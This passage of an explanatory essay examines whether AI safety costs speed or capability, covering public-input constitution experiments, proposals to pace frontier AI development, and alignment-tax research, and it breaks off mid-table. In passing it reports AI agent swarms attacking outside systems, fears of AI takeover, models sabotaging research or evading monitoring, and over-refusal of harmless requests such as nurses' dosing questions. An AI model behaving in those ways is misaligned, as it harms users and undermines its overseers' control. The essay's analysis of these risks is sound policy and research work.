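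The project has tested public input far more than new kinds of company. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes its most informative experiment, run with Anthropic. A representative sample of 1,002 American adults proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. The researchers sorted the voters into two groups by opinion and scored each principle by multiplying the rates of agreement in the two groups, so that neither group could carry a principle alone. The cut-off was 0.723, so a principle backed by 90% of one group and 80% of the other would score 0.72 and just miss it.

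They then trained two models that differed only in their written principles. One used the public's principles and the other used Anthropic's, and about half of the ideas in the two sets overlapped.

| Measure | Public's principles | Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine dimensions |
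| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |

The difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant. Raters also compared how harmful the models were, and the model with Anthropic's principles scored 22 points higher. That gap was barely significant and, on the usual scale, means winning about 53% of comparisons. The paper calls this measure "harmlessness" in the text and "harmfulness" in the table, so it is unclear which model was less harmful.

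The experiment shows that members of the public can choose a model's principles without making it less able. It does not show that safety comes without a trade-off, because both models had safety training. The participants also had no oversight in the strict sense, since they could not inspect the finished model or delay it.

OpenAI ran a similar project, *Collective alignment* (2025), in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. Their preferences matched the company's published rules for model behaviour about 80% of the time, as judged by an AI model applying those rules. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not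 check the final proposals with the participants.

Consultation has at least become cheaper. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2024*, a review of that year, describes a pilot with 1,200 people in 68 countries that cost between a tenth and a hundredth as much as traditional methods, which it says cost $1 million or more. This is some evidence that better methods can expand what is achievable. But most participants accepted a trade-off when asked directly: more than three-quarters said they would give up significant benefits, including advances in health, to prevent any single actor from dominating AI.

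Influence over companies is harder to establish. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, a review of 2025, reports that the organisation's evaluations affected safety decisions and release planning, but it names no release that a company delayed or changed as a result. It also lists Anthropic and OpenAI as partners and Google's charitable arm as a funder, which matters if the evaluations are to serve as independent oversight. The review concludes that "Oversight exists in principle, but usable leverage remains limited."

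### Three claims about cost

People who call the trade-off false may mean that safety never requires a sacrifice, that its benefits outweigh the sacrifice, or that research can make the sacrifice unnecessary. They often defend one of these claims with evidence for another.

The claim that safety never requires a sacrifice would be false if even one necessary safeguard required one, and some planned safeguards look very demanding. Anthropic concedes that the strongest measures in its earlier policy might be impossible without collective action. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

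Anyone who argues that safety is worth more than it costs accepts that there is a trade-off and thinks it worth making. Anthropic's statement that its present safeguards against chemical and biological weapons came at "reasonable costs" is an example, though the company warns that this may not remain true for more capable models. A company that pays for safety may also not receive most of the benefit. If a rule costs a company $10 million, brings it $4 million and spares the public $50 million of harm, society as a whole gains $44 million but the company loses $6 million. The company has no commercial reason to comply unless the law requires it to or makes it pay for the harm.

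The hope that research can remove the trade-off is a forecast. *The case for a negative alignment tax* comes close to this position. It grants that some decisions will still involve a trade-off between performance and alignment, but predicts that new techniques will reduce it. Until researchers find those techniques, a company has to accept a safeguard's drawbacks, wait, or go ahead without it. Someone can therefore be optimistic about the research and still want development to slow down, as Amodei does.

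## The view that the trade-off depends on conditions that can be changed

On a middle view, speed and safety conflict for a company acting alone in a race, because any time it spends on testing helps its rivals, but the conflict shrinks if companies or states slow down together and use the time well.

### From an open letter to a plan

This view became prominent in the second half of 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole field deliberately. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google's Anca Dragan.

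The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Someone could sign that and still oppose using the tools this year, though some news reports, such as ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), made the letter sound more drastic. Some signatories did want more, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who added in a personal comment, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

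Amodei called for a slowdown in September. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night, though Nvidia's Jensen Huang had disagreed two days earlier.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei explains why he rejected a slowdown in 2023 but wants one now. His view has always depended on what researchers would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about these dangers. Today's models do misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes that one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Two developments made the matter urgent for him. AI has been speeding up the development of its own successors (recursive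 self-improvement) since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei fears that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

His reason for waiting until now applies more to alignment research than to oversight. Governments could have used extra time in 2023 to hire inspectors and write laws, even if researchers could have learned little from the models available then.

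Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government support, because antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree among themselves.
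3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He adds that federal law should set a minimum that states may exceed, and that a company that obeys it should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz quotes this passage with approval.

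### Pacing and pausing

Pacing means limiting how fast the most capable systems improve, while a pause stops the improvement. Suppose capability normally rises by two points a month. Companies that stop for six months and then resume at the old rate will gain 12 points in a year, the same as if they had advanced at half speed throughout. But under the pause, safety researchers spend six months with the same models and then face a rapid advance. With pacing, they can study somewhat stronger models every month, and evaluators have longer to examine each step.

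Amodei considers a pause infeasible. He also considers it undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, worries that a country might stop and later have to resume in a worse position. He compares pacing to "flattening the curve". Even the AI Futures Project, which wants a pause as soon as possible, describes a domestic pause as a stopgap until there are rules under which training can resume.

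Leicht supports the general idea but complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. The proposals support his complaint. Amodei says that pacing does not involve halting training, but Lifland and colleagues list a temporary pause among their ways to pace. The open letter calls only for the ability to slow down. Because the term is so vague, opponents can attack policies that supporters don't want, and supporters can claim benefits that no actual policy would deliver.

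Leicht proposes separating three kinds of pacing and eventually combining them. Input limits restrict the resources that go into development, safety gates require a company to meet a standard before going further, and speed limits allow only so much progress in a given period. He thinks that if nobody works out the details beforehand, frightened politicians will use blunt methods such as shutting down a laboratory. There is a loose precedent for this. Parekh recalls that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days.

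### Choosing what to limit

The most direct approach is to limit capability itself. Regulators could base the limit on a score such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into one scale. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most for automating AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

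OpenAI prefers to start from a more basic measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. In November, Pachocki published the company's record of this loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's argument that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs the drawback of showing competitors where OpenAI stands. Pachocki proposes common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that companies would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said agreeing to such limits would be "very wise". OpenAI's stated position is close to Amodei's on slowing down together, although the two companies differ on what to measure.

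Loss comes from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a loss of ln 8, or about 2.1. Researchers often quote e^L instead, called perplexity, which is 8 in this example. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions.

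Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, but argues that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most serious is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practise tasks such as coding and receive rewards for good results. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, report his comparison of four OpenAI models.

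| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower | 137 |

A limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked o3, which is more capable. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit near GPT-4's level would have allowed most of the company's progress. Pretraining has since begun to improve quickly again, so a limit on loss would be more useful now than it would have been then.

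Kaplan's second worry is that a company could cheat by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that can never produce the letter Z assigns it zero probability, so its loss becomes infinite at the first Z in the test, even though the model may be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones might look like ordinary design choices. Thirdly, Kaplan fears that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

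Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is a poor guide to speed, though it may be easier to check because large computing centres are hard to hide. Companies keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of calculation, and Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. He also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a fixed cap on compute would allow the equivalent of nine times as much training after two years.

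The LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, saw Anthropic's disclosure as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing centres, because smaller, unmonitored ones might soon be enough to build dangerous systems. Another user replied that the disclosure covered most, but not all, of Anthropic's models, and that the strongest may have used more.

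A cap on training compute also does not determine how fast algorithms improve. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett studied 36 innovations used in two large language models and concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Auditors could instead limit the compute that a company spends on all its capability research. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), capability research falls from 66% to 20% of a company's compute, and serving customers takes 51%. Companies would log every job and auditors would check the logs. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but argue that further checks could hold the error to about 6%. Someone would also have to decide which jobs count as capability research. In *How should we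 define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) argue for including doubtful cases, because they think missing research that speeds up AI is worse than restricting some that doesn't.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, Dean and Larsen's cut would slow progress by about 42% if research labour, both human and AI, stayed the same. Halving the rate of progress would require cutting research compute by almost four-fifths. If a company's total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a fifth of its chips will do as much work after about ten months as two-thirds did at the start. Research's share of compute would therefore have to keep shrinking to keep research slow.

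The remaining option is to limit AI's part in building new AI. Amodei would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one. Lifland and colleagues have suggested nine months, partly to delay when a model could sabotage the research or train its successor to share its aims. Whether AI's role is the best thing to limit depends on what is speeding up the research. METR credits AI with 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute as well. He therefore favours limits on research compute.

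Kaplan would track several things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI accelerates AI research. This seems more sensible than relying on one measure, because cheating on one would often show up in another. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds how compute is divided and how well people oversee the company's agents. But somebody has to turn these measurements into a rule, and using several measures leaves more room for argument than using one.

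### China and the length of a slowdown

Many critics think that an American slowdown would help China. Leavy (2026) argues this in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said America could not have a moratorium without losing its edge. Amodei is proposing a slowdown milder than a moratorium, but it would still use up some of America's lead.

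Amodei's reply is to slow China as well. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to crack down on smuggling and not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Mowshowitz agrees that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Leicht expects Congress and the White House to be willing to act with or without a Chinese agreement. The AI Futures Project's point that Chinese companies would have less to copy also supports Amodei's reply.

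This reply contains a tension, though, because export controls protect the lead that makes a domestic slowdown possible but also make China less willing to join a global one. China's commerce ministry responded with hostility, and Chinese experts told Qi's newspaper, the state-run *Global Times*, that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain their country. However, *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found scepticism, but not outright rejection, among Chinese technologists and policy experts. Amodei also points to a new hotline on which the two governments can report AI incidents to each other.

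A domestic slowdown may be too short to make superintelligence safe. Lifland believes that work will take many years, in which case the American lead will run out first, whereas Amodei hopes that one or two years could achieve a great deal. Lifland and colleagues still favour starting with a domestic slowdown, because the US government could order companies to slow down with almost no preparation and use the time to seek a wider agreement.

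### Who gains from the plan

Trent (2026) argues in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the proposed slowdown would protect Anthropic from competitors, but whether it would depends on the design. A rule that lets every company improve by the same amount each month keeps the leaders ahead, whereas a fixed ceiling on capability lets followers catch up once the leaders reach it.

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, finds it telling that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. He also rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, because the threat of serious government penalties backs the bank supervisors. The November essay partly answers him by calling for legislation. A company that wanted only protection would also be unlikely both to oppose a liability shield and to leave states free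 to pass stricter laws.

Anthropic's own sacrifices have been modest so far. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve the next, far less than Amodei wants the law to require, and that it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that such a delay gains only two or three days if other research continues. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the news, so investors evidently did not expect the restraint to be ruinous. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing despite real short-term harm to itself, and sometimes doesn't.

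This is a reason to have someone other than the companies set the limits. It does not show that the plan is wrong, since a policy can be good for both the public and the company that proposes it.

### What companies do with the time

Time gained by slowing down is useful only if safety improves in the meantime. Kaplan and Larsen and colleagues both worry that companies under a pretraining limit would keep looking for better training methods. The companies would then build up unused discoveries that rivals could steal, or that they could apply all at once when the limit ended. Capability might then jump almost to where it would have been without the limit, and evaluators would have to deal with months of progress at once.

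Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal. They argue that unused progress makes a slowdown harmful overall only if the later burst of progress does more damage than the earlier delay prevented, and that governments could lift the limits gradually or never. They would prefer to restrict algorithmic research too, which would leave fewer unused discoveries but require much more intrusive oversight.

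OpenAI's version has the advantage that it ties further progress to better monitoring, so companies could not simply wait for a date to pass. But Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki does not say who would judge whether companies had reached the milestone. A company eager to resume would be poorly placed to judge whether it was ready.

Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most problems in practice for today's systems. But if the same practices cannot control superintelligence, spending a year refining them will improve safety little. Amodei's case for pacing therefore needs evidence about how quickly alignment research reduces danger. Gan's and Bostrom's calculations also lack this rate.

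### The price in speed

Even a shared slowdown that works perfectly would delay some of AI's benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Coordination would keep companies from losing customers to rivals, but slowing the whole field by a year would still delay some cures by up to a year. People who hold the middle view therefore accept that there is a trade-off but dispute its size.

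It also does not claim that all three goals can be fully achieved. It recommends development that is safe and supervised but slower. This combination is possible both in a strict trilemma and when only speed and safety conflict, so we could not learn from a successful slowdown which of the two we face.

Leicht suggests that pacing might preserve speed over a longer period. If AI advances so fast that it frightens politicians into a crackdown, the industry could lose far more time than it would by slowing down now. Suppose a crackdown would delay the industry by three years. A one-year slowdown would then save time on average only if it lowered the chance of a crackdown by more than 33 percentage points, say from 60% to below 27%. That is a large reduction, and nobody has shown that pacing would achieve it. A shorter slowdown could save time with a smaller reduction, but it would also leave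 less time for safety work.

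## Does making a model safer make it less capable?

Slowing down gives researchers more time for safety work, but that work may still make models less capable. To measure this, researchers test a model's abilities, train it to be safer and repeat the tests. Any drop in the scores is called the alignment tax on those abilities.

### What the comparison measures

*SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a way of making reasoning models safer, writes the change as

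Δ = J(after) − J(before)

where J is the model's score on reasoning tests. A model that solves 80% of a set of mathematics problems before safety training and 77% afterwards has a tax of three percentage points. Because both scores come from the same model, differences in size or original training data cannot explain the drop, as they might if researchers compared two companies' products.

Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, counts two kinds of alignment tax besides lost performance. One is the resources spent on aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who rate answers. The other is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned enough to release. Before-and-after scores measure neither, which is a serious omission in a dispute about speed.

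Ability tests can also miss refusals of harmless requests. Suppose safety training makes a model refuse to answer one in ten nurses who ask about the maximum dose of a painkiller. The model is now less useful to nurses, even though its algebra score stays the same. These refusals may even raise its score on safety tests, since a model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer.

### Early measurements on GPT-3

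In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The model's scores fell on several standard tests. The researchers then combined training on raters' preferences with further training on the kind of text GPT-3 had originally learned from. The table gives scores for the largest version (175 billion parameters) when each prompt included a few solved examples.

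| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with original text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The mixture removed most of the performance loss. It worked less well when the prompts contained no solved examples. In that setting, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 after ordinary RLHF, and the mixture raised it only to 15.2. The mixture also doubled the training time, so it partly replaced lost performance with a need for more computation. That amount was small, however, since training InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

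Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Supporters of a negative alignment tax have this kind of gain in mind. But the experiment is only indirect evidence about safety, because helpfulness took priority in the training data, and the measured tax came mostly from teaching the model to follow instructions. InstructGPT gave tips on stealing from a grocery store, and when the researchers asked for offensive text, it produced more toxic output than GPT-3 did.

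### Averaging the model before and after

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked the alignment tax during training. They had OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, write several answers to each prompt, then trained it on the one a reward model (a stand-in for human raters) scored highest. As the rewards rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

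The best remedy they found needs no further training. The developer keeps a copy of the model from before RLHF and mixes the two copies, weight by weight:

new weight = (1 − k) × weight before + k × weight after

With k at 0.2, a weight that RLHF moved from 0.10 to 0.60 ends up at 0.20. Lin and colleagues found that this setting reduced the alignment tax without hurting alignment performance, even though it undoes most of RLHF's change to the weights. They recommend it as a default.

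The researchers attribute this to the two copies relying on partly different features of the text, each of which sometimes misleads. An averaged model can use both sets, and varied features are less likely to fail all at once. Averaging helps only where the two copies do similar work. This is more likely in the network's early layers, where features such as word meanings are useful for almost any task. When the researchers averaged only the first 8 of the model's 26 layers, both the reward and the ability scores improved. They therefore developed a version that divides the network into three parts, each with its own k.

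Lin and colleagues also tried this version on Zephyr-7B-β, a larger model. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, and its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9. Both comparisons are with the fully trained Zephyr, not the model before preference training, so they show only that the tax shrank. The researchers acknowledge that some of it remains.

### Larger losses in reasoning models

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Tax* that safety training can do much more damage to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They started with s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model built on Qwen-32B-instruct, and trained it on 1,000 harmful questions with safe replies. The two datasets they used were DirectRefusal, which has a short stock thought before each refusal, and SafeChain, which has long reasoning.

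| Model | Average score on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training with DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than Qwen had been before any reasoning training. The training took about 10 minutes on eight chips, or 15 minutes with SafeChain, so the tax would seem trivial if measured only in time or money.

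Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. DirectRefusal trains a model on a thousand examples of thinking briefly and then giving up, and the model may carry that habit over to mathematics. The loss would then come from how the examples demonstrate refusal rather than from learning to refuse harmful requests.

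The tax also varied widely between models. On GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, a DeepSeek model of the same size lost 15.2 points with DirectRefusal but only 1.0 with SafeChain. Huang and colleagues suspect that SafeChain did little damage because another DeepSeek model had written its reasoning, so the style was familiar. SafeChain also improved safety less, cutting harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO-32B, lost 8.1 points with SafeChain and became very slightly more harmful. Since SafeChain made LIMO-32B worse on both counts, it was a bad method for that model, and we can't use this result to locate the trade-off frontier.

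Researchers have since tried many remedies. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) divides them into changes to the safety data and changes to the training algorithm, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* does both. It first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards answers that pass automatic checks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier methods reduced the safety tax but left a slight loss of capability.

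### Keeping safety training away from other abilities

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, try to prevent the damage instead of repairing it. Much of a language model consists of layers that multiply an input by a matrix of weights. Call the matrix W, the inputs that arise in general tasks K, and the change made by safety training Δ. If ΔK = 0, then

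(W + Δ)K = WK

and the layer handles those tasks exactly as it did before. Changes that satisfy this condition lie in what mathematicians call the null space of K. The method finds them as follows:

1. Run 1,000 examples of common-sense, mathematics and programming tasks through the model, and record the inputs to each layer.
2. Use a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to find which directions those inputs use and which they leave almost unused.
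3. Build a projection that keeps only the almost unused directions.
4. At each step of safety training, calculate the change that would make the model's answers safer, and apply the projection to it before changing the weights.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output. General tasks give it inputs such as (5, 0), where the second number is always zero, and safety training would change its weights by (3, 4). The projection reduces this change to (0, 4). On the input (5, 0), the output then changes by 0 × 5 + 4 × 0 = 0. On a harmful request with the input (1, 2), it changes by 8, compared with 11 without the projection, so most of the safety effect remains. If the second number were also zero for harmful requests, however, the projection would remove the whole effect.

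Niu and colleagues tested the method on two open models. In the first two rows of the table, lower is better.

| Test (%) | Llama3-8B before | Llama3-8B after | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers (HarmBench) | 7.5 | 0.2 | 13.8 | 0.5 |
| Harmful answers (SORRY-Bench) | 34.2 | 16.8 | 41.9 | 19.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.8 | 63.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.4 | 76.4 | 81.7 | 82.0 |
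| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 13.4 | 13.4 | 24.1 | 24.1 |
| Following instructions (AlpacaEval) | 96.2 | 93.2 | 94.4 | 94.3 |

The largest loss in the results is 2.9 points, for Llama3 on AlpacaEval, slightly more than the maximum of 2.67% that Niu and colleagues give in their text. Both the projection and a rival method, W-DOOR, cut harmful answers from Qwen on HarmBench to 0.5%, but Qwen's score in school mathematics fell by 24 points with W-DOOR and not at all with the projection. At least in this case, nearly all of the lost capability came from the method rather than from making the model safer.

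The researchers also tested the same training without the projection. With no other constraint, the models became safe but much less capable. Using the usual constraint instead, a penalty for drifting away from the original model, protected their abilities but lost much of the safety. The projection preserved most of both, and each training step took about a fifth less time than with the penalty.

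The method still involves some trade-off. When Niu and colleagues raised the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000, the models kept more of their abilities but became less safe, because protecting more directions leaves fewer for safety training to use. The mathematical guarantee also covers only inputs like those in the sample. Both models already refused most harmful requests at the start, so the results show how making them safer still affects capability, but not how much capability an untrained model would lose in being made safe.

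### Young's geometric theory

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, offers a theory of why the tax is large in some cases and small in others. A model represents a piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. Young assumes that moving this point in one direction makes the model safer and that moving it in another makes the model better at some task. The angle between the two directions is α. Training can move the point only a limited distance B, the budget, because developers penalise large departures from the original model. If ΔS is the gain in safety and ΔC the change in capability, the best attainable combinations are

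ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

Suppose B is 1 and α is 120°, so the two directions point partly away from each other. Then cos α is −0.5 and sin α is about 0.87. A developer who uses the whole budget to move in the safety direction gains 1 in safety and loses 0.5 in capability. Setting ΔC to −0.5 in the formula gives the same safety gain, 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. A developer who accepts no loss of capability sets ΔC to 0 and still gains about 0.87 in safety. Avoiding the capability loss therefore means giving up about 13% of the maximum safety gain.

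This is how Young explains the success of null-space projection, which moves a model only in directions that don't affect its capabilities. Averaging does less well in the theory. Scaling the full safety move down to 87% also gives a gain of 0.87, but capability still falls by 0.43. The theory is hard to reconcile with Lin and colleagues' finding that averaged models sometimes beat the fully trained ones on both alignment and ability, because if effects are linear, shrinking a move cannot increase its gain.

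When α is 60°, the two directions partly align, and the full safety gain of 1 adds 0.5 to capability. Young summarizes the relation between safety and capability with a tax rate, τ, which equals cos² α for a single capability.

| Angle α | Capability change at the greatest safety gain | Safety gain with capability unchanged | Tax rate τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| 60° | +0.5 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
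| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Squaring removes the minus sign, so τ is 0.25 both when safety training harms a capability and when it helps. Young describes α = 0 as an unavoidable trade-off, but the formula then reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together. They conflict at α = 180°. Young's fuller equations keep the sign and allow for a negative tax, but Young proposes that developers measure τ for each ability before they begin safety training. They would learn how strongly the training is likely to affect mathematics, for example, but not whether the model will get better or worse at it. Reporting cos α instead would fix this, because it keeps the sign.

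The theory also predicts how the tax rate changes as models grow. Young divides the rate into a part that comes from the tasks themselves and a part that comes from crowding. A model has to fit many features into a limited number of dimensions, so unrelated features overlap by chance. If m unrelated capabilities share d dimensions, the crowding part is on average about m/d. With 100 such capabilities, it would fall from 0.1 to 0.01 as the model's width grew from 1,000 to 10,000 dimensions. If the number of capabilities grew as fast as the width, it would not fall.

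Making models larger would not remove the overlap between useful and harmful abilities where the tasks themselves require the same skills or knowledge. Young's example is persuasive writing, which requires a writer to model the reader's beliefs and anticipate objections, just as manipulation does. Some knowledge of chemistry is likewise useful for both legitimate work and making dangerous compounds. As models grow, the loss of ability from making them safer should therefore shrink towards zero for some abilities and level off above zero for others. Researchers could test this prediction by measuring the loss for each ability in small and large models of the same family.

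Young reports no such test, and says that the links to earlier experiments are retrospective and should not count as evidence. The theory also makes strong assumptions, that safety and capability correspond to straight directions and that the changes are small. Its results describe average inputs, not the worst ones an attacker can find, and Young expects safety that withstands attacks to reduce capability more. For now, the theory is most useful for understanding how a model can be made safer with almost no loss of capability up to a point, and with a large loss beyond it.

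### When better reasoning weakens safety

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, reasoning training raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4% before any safety training began. So making a model more capable can also make it less safe.

*When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined this effect in Qwen3 models, which let users switch written reasoning on or off. Switching it on raised the 32-billion-parameter model's mathematics score from 12% to 43%, and its rate of harmful responses to harmful requests from 7.6% to 23.1%. When its reasoning was long, the model tended to focus on carrying out a request, for example by planning a detailed tutorial, and to miss that the request was harmful. Another Qwen3 model's harmful responses nearly doubled, from 7.4% to 14.1%, while its mathematics score barely changed (41.7% to 42.1%), so safety can decline even when reasoning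 hardly improves.

Training had a similar effect. Yan and colleagues trained eight open models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions, and the rate of harmful responses rose by about 5 percentage points on average. The increase was 14 points in one model and close to zero in several others. To check whether the reasoning was responsible, rather than the mathematical text itself, the researchers also trained models on similar passages that only required copying, and the rate hardly changed.

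The kind of reasoning in the training solutions mattered more than its length. Yan and colleagues identified several lazy habits, such as looking for confirmation of a first guess instead of checking it. All eight models became more harmful when trained on mathematics solutions rewritten to include these habits. With solutions of similar length but without the habits, five of the eight became less harmful than they were before the mathematics training. Mixtral-8x7B became much more harmful even with solutions that lacked the habits, so better training data is at best a partial remedy.

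Part of the cause may be that safe behaviour and mathematical ability share components. The researchers located neurons that the models' safe behaviour depended on and found that training in mathematics changed them more than it changed comparison neurons. This fits Young's idea of overlapping directions but doesn't show how much of the overlap is unavoidable.

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) looked at more kinds of behaviour. It compared open models before and after three types of reasoning training: imitation of worked solutions, reinforcement learning, and distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's output.

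| Behaviour | Before | Worked solutions | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
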